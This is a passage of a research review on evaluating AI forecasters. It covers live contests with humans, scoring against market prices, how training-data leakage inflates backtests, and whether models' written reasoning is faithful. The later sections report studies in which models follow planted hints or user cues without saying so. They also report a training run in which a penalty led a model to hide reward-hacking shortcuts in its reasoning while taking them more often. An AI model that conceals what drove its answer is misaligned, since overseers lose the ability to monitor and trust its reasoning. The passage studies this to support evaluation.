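Tao and colleagues recorded search results every two days until shortly before the event, preserving both the text of the pages and the selection each search service returned. Because the queries are fixed, a forecaster can't search for anything else. In the cases where the models trailed the market most, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models didn't see as to information they misread.

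### Live tests in late 2026

Testing forecasters on questions that have not yet been resolved rules out leaks through training data, later web pages and the choice of questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, is skeptical of claims based on backtests that AI matches superforecasters, partly because many of the studies acknowledge leaks. By late 2026, however, live tests also showed AI forecasters performing close to the best human forecasters.

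In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model tested on ForecastBench scored 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that models would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from forecasting sites.

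The superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024, so the two groups mostly answered different questions. The Institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in the autumn of 2026.

Metaculus compares people with AI systems, which it calls bots, on the same questions at the same time. Its tournaments set a team of the best bots against professional forecasters. In the spring of 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for each season so far. A negative score means that the professionals did better.

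| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in the summer of 2026 was far too small to tell apart from luck (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots together. An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth.

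In November, Scott Alexander concluded in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. It is less clear how well they handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

These live results are much better evidence of skill than a high score in a leaky backtest. But bots can look up market prices unless the organisers prevent it, so matching the best human forecasters does not show how much a system adds to what the crowd already knows.

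### Scoring the edge over the crowd

Paleka and colleagues propose giving every forecaster the market price and scoring only how much the forecaster improves on it. For each question, the tester subtracts the forecaster's Brier score from the market's, so a forecaster who copies the price always gets zero.

Suppose the market says 70% and a forecaster says 80%. If the event happens, the forecaster gains 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05. If it doesn't, the forecaster loses 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15. When the true chance is 80%, the average result is

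0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.15 = +0.01,

and when the true chance is 70%, it is

0.7 × 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.15 = −0.01.

Changing the price therefore helps only if the forecaster knows something the price doesn't already reflect. Such small differences take hundreds of questions to detect, and the method works only for questions that have a market or another crowd forecast. The forecasts must also be made before the answers are known, since a forecaster that has seen the answer will beat any market.

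Few AI systems pass this test. Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. After allowing for the number of comparisons, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The comparison was demanding because the entrants were given an older, slightly less accurate price. But 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard also did no better than a program that repeated the older price.

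Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to showing a real advantage, with average Brier scores about 0.02 better than the market's. Dominus tested these two separately, without correcting for the other 525, because other people had already singled them out. Being singled out by others is a weaker safeguard for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute had named it for its high rank on the same leaderboard, so the winner's curse still applies. The superforecasters' result comes from only 57 questions, all forecast on one day, and a few events may have decided many of them.

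General-purpose models do worse. In results that Tao and colleagues recorded in September 2026, the best of four models scored 0.217 just before the events, against 0.176 for the market. The models nearly matched the market on standard sports bets but fell behind on questions such as album sales and awards. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches before they were played, and none beat the market's Brier score. The share of forecasts that cited the market ranged from 12% to 100% across the models.

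Trading profits also measure a forecaster's edge over the market price, because someone who agrees with the price has no reason to trade. The *Hindustan Times* article reports that one developer of an AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Copying market prices couldn't have produced that profit, but it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and a few of the most successful traders in a large market will have been very lucky.

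A forecaster that does worse than the market may still add useful information. A tester can check by combining its forecasts with the market's and seeing whether the mixture beats the market alone. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that the mixture did beat the market for a system slightly less accurate than the market on 1,610 questions. Tao and colleagues tried the same test with the average forecast of their models, and the mixture did worse than the market alone, even when they gave the market more weight.

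## How much leakage inflates a forecasting score

To estimate how much leakage inflates a backtest score, testers usually compare a model's results on events from before its training cutoff with its results on later ones. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting agents, compared each model's accuracy with and without the questions that began before its cutoff. It treated a drop in accuracy when those questions were excluded as a sign that the model may have relied partly on memory.

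In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie ran this kind of check on questions that should have been free of leakage. They tested GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax-M3 on ForecastBench questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after the model's stated cutoff, which left 332 to 767 questions per model. They scored each forecast by how much it improved on the crowd's Brier score, then split each model's questions by date into an earlier and a later half.

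Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. A tester who saw this in an ordinary backtest would have blamed leakage. These gaps are large for the field, given that the best model in the test by Tao and colleagues trailed the market by 0.041.

The gaps came from the length of the period. MiniMax-M3, the only model that passed, had the latest cutoff and so the shortest period. When Zhang and Stadie tested all five models on that period, which began in March 2026, every gap was between 0.001 and 0.017 and none was significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008.

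The stated cutoffs may have been wrong, and the models may have seen some of the answers. Zhang and Stadie reply that a model with leaked answers would have kept its gap in the shared period, but that only rules out training data that ran past March 2026. If a model's data ran a few months beyond its stated cutoff, the shared period would have excluded the leaked questions, and the gap would still have vanished. For this to explain all four failures, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot would each have had to understate a cutoff, which is possible but less likely than a cause that affects every model.

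### Skill, recency and leakage

That common cause is *recency*, the legitimate information a model has because a question is close to its training cutoff. If a model's training data end in June, they include the candidates and latest polls for a July election, but they may not include who is standing in an election the following March, which the crowd knows. The model will do worse on the March election even though neither result leaked into its training data.

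A backtest score therefore mixes skill, recency and leakage. Recency and leakage both depend on where a question falls relative to the cutoff, so the difference between scores before and after the cutoff reflects both.

More data can't separate them. Let m be the average Brier score that a tester measures on questions from before the cutoff. Let m₀ be the score the same model would have got using only legitimate knowledge, and L the improvement due to leakage. Then

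m = m₀ − L.

The tester sees only m. Suppose it is 0.15, and the model scores 0.20 on questions from after the cutoff. At least three accounts fit:

| What happened | Honest score before the cutoff | Leakage | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model legitimately knew more about the earlier period | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Both periods were equally hard for it | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| The earlier questions were harder | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

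The forecasts and outcomes can be identical in all three rows. Asking more questions would measure the 0.15 more precisely, but wouldn't show how much leakage lowered it. Since the worst possible Brier score is 1, leakage could have lowered the score by anything from 0 to 0.85. A tester who assumes that the model without leakage would have done at least as well as always answering 0.5 can reduce the upper limit to 0.10, but the scores alone can't justify that assumption.

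For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a backtest is free of leakage. The questions from before the cutoff may have been harder, and leakage may have made up for the difference.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, had already proved a related result about individual forecasts. Suppose a researcher tells a model to use only information from before a certain date. A right answer may come from good reasoning or from memorized outcomes. A wrong answer may be a real forecasting error, or the model may have memorized the outcome and still imitated what people expected at the time. Without further assumptions, the researcher therefore can't infer anything from the answer about what the model would have predicted if its training had stopped on that date. The same is true of a model trained to forget later events, because it may only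 have learned to keep them out of its answers.

Accuracy can be so high that memory is the only plausible explanation. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth exceeded 2.5% in each quarter. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before the pretended cutoff and 98.0% of those after it. It was right for only 40% of quarters after its real cutoff, but there were just a handful of these. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that such instructions also fail on forecasting questions.

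Researchers sometimes report a backtest as their main result and add a few questions from after the training cutoff to show that accuracy holds up. Lopez-Lira and colleagues showed that this check is weak evidence when the later sample is small. With 20 later questions and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the check would usually miss a 10-point advantage from memory.

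### How a partial leak raises the score

A model doesn't need to remember an outcome outright for leakage to matter. It may have read something that merely makes the outcome look more likely. Zhang and Stadie describe this by supposing that leaked knowledge moves a forecast some fraction w of the way from the honest forecast h to the outcome Y. The resulting forecast P is

P = (1 − w)h + wY.

Subtracting Y from both sides gives the error that remains:

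P − Y = (1 − w)(h − Y).

The Brier score is the square of this error. If b₀ = (h − Y)² is the honest score, the score with leakage is (1 − w)²b₀, and the leak has improved it by

b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀ · w(2 − w).

Suppose the honest forecast is 0.4 and the event happens.

| Fraction of the way to the outcome (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0% |
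| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

Because the score squares the error, halving the error cuts its square to a quarter. A leak that moves a forecast halfway to the correct answer therefore gives three-quarters of the improvement that knowing the answer would give.

The other factor, b₀, depends on how wrong the forecast would have been without the leak. If the model would have given the correct answer a probability of 0.9 anyway, its score would have been 0.01, and even perfect memory can improve that by only 0.01. The percentage of leaked questions is therefore a poor guide to how much leakage inflates the score. If a model has memorised 10% of the answers in a test, its average score improves by 0.036 if it would otherwise have given those answers a probability of 0.4, but by only 0.001 if it would have given them 0.9.

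The formula assumes that leaked knowledge never moves a forecast away from the actual outcome, and it applies only to the Brier score. On a programming test, suppose a model would solve a problem with probability p₀ without memorisation and has probability w of reproducing a memorised solution. Leakage then raises its expected success rate by w(1 − p₀), so halving w halves the gain.

### Two ways to estimate the leakage

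To separate a leak's contribution from the rest of a score, a tester needs an estimate of how the model would have done without the leak. Zhang and Stadie propose two sources for this estimate.

A tester can estimate leakage from the change in a model's Brier score at its training cutoff. The model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as questions get further from its training data, but its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. If the score suddenly gets worse there, the size of the jump estimates the leakage. Economists call this method *regression discontinuity*. It assumes that the tester knows the cutoff date and that nothing else, such as the kind of question asked, changes abruptly on that date.

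The jump in score at the training cutoff measures leakage only for events just before it. That leakage may be unusually low because web pages about those events have had little time to enter the training data. Some outcomes from just after the cutoff were also nearly certain before it, as when one candidate had an overwhelming lead in the polls. Both effects make the jump smaller, so a model with no visible jump may still have memorized a lot about earlier years.

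A tester can try to estimate leakage over the whole period before the cutoff by fitting a curve to the leak-free scores after it and extending the curve backwards. Zhang and Stadie tried this on a programming test but didn't use the correction, which for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.175 to +0.102 depending on the curve and how much data they fitted.

The alternative, *difference-in-differences*, is to compare the model with another one that can't have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the model scores 0.14 before its cutoff and 0.20 after it, a change of 0.06, while the clean model scores 0.19 and 0.21 on the same questions, a change of 0.02. If recency and difficulty account for 0.02 in both, the remaining 0.04 is leakage, and the first model's corrected score for the earlier period is 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18.

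The clean model can be worse overall, but its performance has to change between the two periods by the same amount as the tested model's would without leakage. A very weak model has so little information about recent events that it has almost no recency advantage to lose. If it is used as the comparison, the tested model's recency advantage looks like leakage. When Zhang and Stadie replaced a well-matched comparison model with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, their leakage estimate for Qwen3.5 rose from 0.020 to 0.055, though neither figure was significantly above zero. A comparison model with a larger recency advantage than the tested model makes leakage look smaller than it is. Nobody can fully check that the two changes match, because the tested model's leak-free scores from before the cutoff are unavailable.

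### Planting a leak

Zhang and Stadie then tested the two methods on a leak they had created. They continued training two copies of the same Qwen3.5 model on 95 million tokens (pieces of words) of ordinary text, mixed with news-style documents about past forecasting questions. One copy's documents stated what had happened, while the other's covered the same topics at the same length without the outcomes, so both copies gained the same legitimate knowledge.

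The researchers randomly assigned each of 988 questions 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents. They had left out questions that the original model already answered correctly and confidently, so the leak could raise the score more than it would in a typical test.

On questions with no documents, the two copies scored almost the same, with a difference of −0.003. A single document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. Even 64 documents moved forecasts only an estimated 42% of the way to the outcome, far short of complete memorisation.

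The formula b₀ · w(2 − w) predicts larger gains where the forecast made without the leak was further off. When the researchers sorted the questions by the error of that forecast, the gain at 64 documents rose from 0.010 in the easiest fifth to 0.128 in the hardest. This comparison partly favours the formula, because the forecast made with the leak has more room to look better on questions where the other happened to do badly. The researchers also sorted the questions into three groups by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand. From least to most uncertain, the gains were 0.068, 0.068 and 0.053, while the formula with a constant w predicted 0.054, 0.069 and 0.127. The model seems to have used leaked information less on hard questions, so the formula is safer as an upper limit there.

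The leak showed up as a jump of 0.052 at the planted cutoff in the copy whose documents included the outcomes. The clean copy's jump was 0.012, which was not significant. More recent information in the clean copy's documents improved its score by 0.036 over the original model on those topics, but this produced no clear jump at the cutoff.

However, the jump was about twice the true inflation, which averaged 0.024 per question. Most of the planted outcomes (83%) were "no", so the copy had also learned to favour "no" in general. This barely hurt its scores on the earlier questions, where few answers were "yes", but it worsened the Brier score on later questions by 0.028. A jump can therefore reflect both better scores before the cutoff and worse scores after it, and a tester who subtracted the whole jump would overcorrect.

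The leak in these copies came from a short extra round of training. For evidence from full training, Zhang and Stadie reanalysed results from Hubble, a set of models that other researchers had trained from scratch with test questions and answers inserted in the data. Accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point when an item appeared once, 21 points when it appeared 16 times and 40 points when it appeared 256 times. These were ordinary knowledge questions with no dates, so they couldn't be used to test the confusion with recency.

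### Results for leading models

With the same methods, Zhang and Stadie found little leakage in current models. In one set of tests, they looked for a jump in score at each model's cutoff, relative to MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7. In the other, they compared changes in score around July 2025 with those of GPT-5. They chose GPT-5 before seeing the results because its scores on clean questions were similar to those of Qwen3.5, their main target.

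| Test | Model | Estimated leakage | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at the cutoff | DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Jump at the cutoff | Kimi K2.6 | 0.022 | 0.111 |
| Jump at the cutoff | GPT-5.4 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| Jump at the cutoff | GPT-5.5 | 0.034 | 0.053 |
| Matched model | Qwen3.5 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| Matched model | Kimi K2.6 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
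| Matched model | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| Matched model | GLM-4.7 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| Matched model | MiniMax-M3 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

None of the estimates is significantly above zero. The usual before-and-after check showed a significant gap of 0.039 for MiniMax-M3, but the gap disappeared in the comparison with GPT-5.

These results are weak evidence, because only three of the nine tests had an 80% chance of detecting a jump as large as the planted one, 0.052 (last column). The estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 are significantly below zero, which suggests that GPT-5 wasn't a good match for them and that the comparison subtracted too much. Qwen3.5's maker gives only a year for its cutoff, and the July boundary probably fell within the training period, so the test would have missed leakage that was equally strong on both sides of the boundary.

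A more sensitive test gave a different result for GPT-5.5. Zhang and Stadie compared its backtest with forecasts that two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, had submitted to ForecastBench. Those forecasts can't contain a leak because they were submitted before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

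This is fairly good evidence of leakage. The smaller estimate in the table, 0.034, doesn't contradict it. The comparison models there had cutoffs in January 2026, so their training data may have included the same outcomes. If so, the leak would have improved both sides' scores and canceled out in the comparison.

But only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, all from a 90-day period. The confidence interval allows for links between questions from the same site and month, but not for a single event deciding questions on several sites. The researchers also found a significant jump of 0.030 on 1 April 2026, when there was no cutoff, and jumps of up to 0.048 in other such checks. The jump for GPT-5.5 is larger than any of these. Even if it is real, the inflation per question could be much smaller than the jump, as the planted leak shows.

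The jump method did find leaks in older models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with known release dates. GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff relative to newer models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant jump at the other dates tested.

### Removing names from the news

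Financial researchers have tried to prevent leakage instead of measuring it. Hiding which company a headline is about makes it harder for a model to use training data about what happened to the share price. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, replaced company and product names with "Blahblahblah". They asked GPT-3.5 whether each headline was good or bad news for the company's shares, and simulated buying the shares after good news and betting against them after bad news.

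Trading on the original headlines earned less during the period covered by the training data, when it should have earned more if memory had been the main influence. The table shows average daily returns for two collections of headlines, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Period | Collection | Original headlines | Names removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the training data | Collected from the web | 25.08 | 30.97 |
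| Within the training data | Thomson Reuters | 10.74 | 13.84 |
| After the cutoff | Collected from the web | 16.32 | 11.09 |
| After the cutoff | Thomson Reuters | 6.07 | 12.23 |

Only the difference in the second row is significant at the 5% level. Glasserman and Lin concluded that the model's general knowledge of a company interfered with its use of the headline, and that this hurt its predictions more than any memory of the next day's price helped them. The comparison measures only the net effect, so it doesn't rule out such memory.

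In one case, the model rated Pfizer's plan to buy the drug company Allergan as bad news for Allergan when given the company's name and as good news without it. Allergan's shares rose 6% in the next trading period, but the deal collapsed six months later. Knowledge of the later collapse may have made the model's short-term forecast worse. The inflation formula doesn't account for this kind of leak.

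Removing names doesn't always hide the company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the opening remarks from companies' calls with investors, with names, numbers, places and dates removed. It identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and the quarter and year in 93.2% of Apple's calls. It also correctly identified Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from a transcript that mentioned production delays, a large order and a change in the tax laws.

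A model that can't name the company may still recognise the industry or the state of the economy, so this test can't prove that the text is free of leakage. Removing more detail lowers that risk but also takes away information a forecaster could legitimately use. If the model then forecasts badly, a researcher can't tell whether it lacks skill or the text contains too little information.

### Models trained only on old text

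A more direct solution is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They selected web pages by the date a program collected them, so the 2015 model's data may include pages much older than 2015 but none newer. To teach the models to follow instructions, they built examples almost entirely from words in each year's pages, because examples written freely by a modern model could have included knowledge from after the cutoff.

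The models then rated 61,290 sets of news headlines about companies. In the clean test, each year's headlines went to the model whose training data ended the year before. In the leaky test, the 2024 model rated all of them. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a next-day return 28.3 basis points higher in the clean test and 33.0 higher in the leaky one. By this measure, the later training data inflated the result by about a sixth.

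Yan and colleagues emphasise a larger figure. They found that the difference between the two models' ratings of each headline predicted returns by itself, adding 26.4 basis points per standard deviation. Some of that could arise without any knowledge of the future, because two imperfect ratings of the same headline usually predict better together than either does alone. The second rating would therefore improve the prediction even if both models had the same cutoff.

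He, Lv and colleagues (2025) reached a milder conclusion about the same kind of task in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*. They judged the bias to be modest because trading on the ratings of their model, which had seen no later text, gave about the same return for its risk as using leading models that had. They also stress that the bias varies with the model and the application. Similar results don't prove that the leading models had no leak, because a model without leakage could match a leaky one by being better at the task.

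Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date still depend on that text being dated correctly. In April 2026, researchers released talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* reports that the model assigns lower probability to descriptions of historical events after its cutoff, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s, as expected if its training data doesn't cover them. But Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that the model correctly identified Franklin D. Roosevelt as president from 1933.

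The developers also trained a version on modern text with the same design and amount of computing, which is a fairer comparison than an unrelated modern model. But talkie is too small and too poor at reasoning to forecast reliably, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes. A larger dated model could forecast better, but it would be hard to use as the clean comparison for a current one. Its cutoff would have to come before every question in the backtest, so by the later questions its knowledge would be much more out of date than the tested model's.

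## Whether a forecast's stated reasoning shows its basis

Most AI forecasters write out their reasoning, so a tester who suspects a leak can start by checking it for events that happened after the chosen date. Finding one confirms a leak, but if there are none, the forecast may still depend on leaked knowledge that the model left out.

A *rationale* is the reasoning a predictor writes out for its answer. When a language model writes it before answering, researchers call it a *chain of thought*. A rationale is *faithful* if it states what actually determined the answer, and *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing. Suppose a model has memorized that a parliament ratified a treaty in November, and a tester asks it to forecast ratification as of September. The model writes that parliaments ratify about 90% of such treaties and forecasts 93%. This rationale is plausible, and the 90% may be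 correct, but it is unfaithful if the model would have answered 93% whatever the usual rate was. A rationale can also be faithful but implausible, for example if a model forecasts 93% because the treaty has an even number of pages and gives that as its reason.

Whether a rationale is faithful therefore depends on what the answer would have been in other circumstances. If it is faithful, the answer should stay the same when a tester changes something the rationale doesn't mention.

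### Planted hints

The usual test is to add a hint to a question and check whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, who gave models prompts with hints pointing to a particular answer, such as an expert's supposed opinion. The hints changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) gives a lower overall rate for the same study, well under 20%. It also reports the study's conclusion that reading a model's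 reasoning can reveal unwanted behaviour but can't rule it out.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, each with four possible answers. Each model answered a question first without a hint, then with a hint pointing to a wrong answer that Young had picked at random. If the model switched to that wrong answer, Young counted the answer as influenced, and another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. It did in 69.7% of the 10,276 influenced answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

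| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young used a second method, which counted a rationale as faithful if it contained certain phrases and had a panel of models judge the rest. That raised the overall rate to 82.6% and the rate for the professor hint to 97.3%. A model can easily mention a professor without saying that the professor's opinion decided its answer. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's main analysis, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found, perhaps because Young's hints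 were more explicit and the judge more lenient.

The rate also depends on whether the tester reads the reasoning or the final answer. In a rough keyword count of cases where the hint influenced the answer, models mentioned it in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in their final answers about 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. In either case, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

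Some answers that look influenced by a hint may be coincidences. A model that is unsure may change its answer for no particular reason, and with three other options it will pick the hinted one about a third of the time. Its rationale would then be correct to leave out the hint. *CRoS* (2026) describes a stricter design that uses only questions the model gets right without a hint. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

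Testers plant wrong answers because a model that copied a correct hint would give the same reply as one that worked out the answer. Pfungst stayed bent forward past the right number of taps for the same reason. But a leak in a backtest points to the right answer, and models may treat helpful hints differently. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that holds for forecasting, models would acknowledge leaks less often than the rates in the table suggest.

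### Cues that arrive through a tool

AI forecasters get much of their information from search tools, but most planted-hint tests put the hint in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared hints in user messages with hints in tool outputs in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees, along with information about which side the user favoured. In both placements, the information was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer those views.

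The researchers checked whether the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the user's views. For all 15 models, the reasoning included such a decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from a message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

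A low rate matters less if the model rarely follows the cue. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculated how often a model follows a cue without saying so:

unstated following = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that say so).

The rate at which a model follows the cue without disclosing it is 10% both for a model that follows the cue in 50% of answers and discloses this in 80% of those, and for one that follows it in only 10% of answers and never discloses it. By this measure too, every model did 3 to 21 points worse when the cue came from a tool.

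Part of this difference may come from coincidence. Each question had only two sides, so an answer could match the user's view without being influenced by it. The researchers reduced this problem by using only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue. But if information from tools influences models less, more of the matches in those cases will be accidental, and a rationale that doesn't mention the user's view will more often be correct.

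Gema and colleagues also tried to improve the models' rationales by changing the instructions. Models had differed in how open they were about cues in the user's message and cues from a tool. Asking them to say where each piece of information came from and how it shaped the answer narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

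The researchers then had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and rate how strongly each answer was tailored. Its AUC was 0.71 to 0.73, where guessing gives 0.5. Reading the reasoning as well as the answer raised its AUC by 0.010 to 0.019 when the cue was in the user's message, but had no detectable effect when the cue came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained 0.020 to 0.027 in every condition. The reasoning therefore contained a little useful information.

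### Training that changes what a model writes

Training can make rationales less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty for *reward hacking* (earning a high score in training through a shortcut the developers did not intend) also affected the model's written reasoning.

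Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with it became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty likely caused the rise in unmentioned shortcuts.

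If the shortcuts became 26% more common, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention rose from 11 to 46. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement.

Such omissions may occur even when the reasoning itself is not penalised. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small experiments in which researchers penalised models for mentioning, in their final output, a form of cheating. The models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning as well.

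Similarly, if developers penalised a forecasting model for every reference to events after the chosen date, the model might stop mentioning those events but still use its knowledge of them.

### Asking a model to forget

An easy way to backtest a model on old events is to tell it to ignore everything after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested this with nine models and questions from Metaculus tournaments. About 200 of the questions were settled before every model's training cutoff, and about 275 were settled after every cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only what was known before 1 January 2023. If this worked, a model should do about as well on the earlier questions, whose outcomes were probably in its training data, as on the later ones, whose outcomes could not have been.

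All nine models still did better on the earlier questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap on average, but it closed 91% for business questions and only 33% for politics. Elections and wars get far more coverage than company results, so models may remember them better.

The rationales rarely showed this. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step and use nothing from after the given date, 98.8% of the rationales from the three models trained specifically for reasoning, and 98.2% of those from the other six, didn't refer to later events. Yet the reasoning models had the larger remaining gap in Brier score, 0.097 against 0.067. GPT-4o checked the rationales for these references and agreed with human checkers on 94% of a sample of 36, so missed references probably don't explain the gap.

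The researchers suggest that training for reasoning teaches models to write acceptable arguments for answers they already remember. They didn't test this directly, and three models are too few to separate the effect of this training from other differences between them.

A forecast's rationale is also harder to check than a mathematical proof, because many different arguments are defensible. A Gemini model, for example, was asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. It wrote that such ceasefires are rare, suggested starting from 10–20% and answered 4%. The researchers read this as a justification for a known outcome, but a well-informed person who did not know the outcome could have written the same thing. A tester would need many such forecasts to check whether the model's answers move from its stated starting points towards the actual outcomes more often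 than a good forecaster's would.

The researchers contrast this with a question about a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by January 2025, which the model gave a 45% chance. They treat the outcome as unknown to the model, but the ceasefire began in November 2024, before the January 2025 cutoff they list for the model. The example therefore does not show what a forecast without leakage looks like.

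#### Leakage or recency

A gap between scores before and after a cutoff can reflect recency as well as leakage, so the remaining gap alone doesn't prove that the models remembered outcomes.

The researchers reply mainly by comparing two models on the same questions, all settled in the last three months of 2024. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024, before any of the outcomes, while DeepSeek-V3.2's ended around the turn of the year and could have included most of them. DeepSeek did better, with a Brier score of 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204. On questions settled after both models' training data ended, DeepSeek did slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21, so it isn't simply the better forecaster.

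The comparison rules out easier earlier questions as the explanation, but not recency, because DeepSeek had also read that autumn's news, including polls and negotiations, and GPT-5.1 had not. The researchers say that both models faced the questions at the same distance, one to three months, but this measures the time left before each question was settled, while recency depends on the time since a model's training data ended. The difference of 0.068 is also not much larger than the gaps of up to 0.061 that Zhang and Stadie found on questions that should have been free of leakage.

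This matters less for whether the instruction works. Both models were instructed to ignore everything after 2022, including the autumn 2024 polls as well as the results. If both had followed the instruction, DeepSeek's extra months of training data would have made no difference. The comparison is therefore good evidence that telling a model to forget doesn't work, but weak evidence that DeepSeek remembered outcomes.

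Each model's score got worse around its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. Such a sudden change suggests leakage, but the scores are three-month averages, so a rapid decline as the models' information became less recent could look the same.

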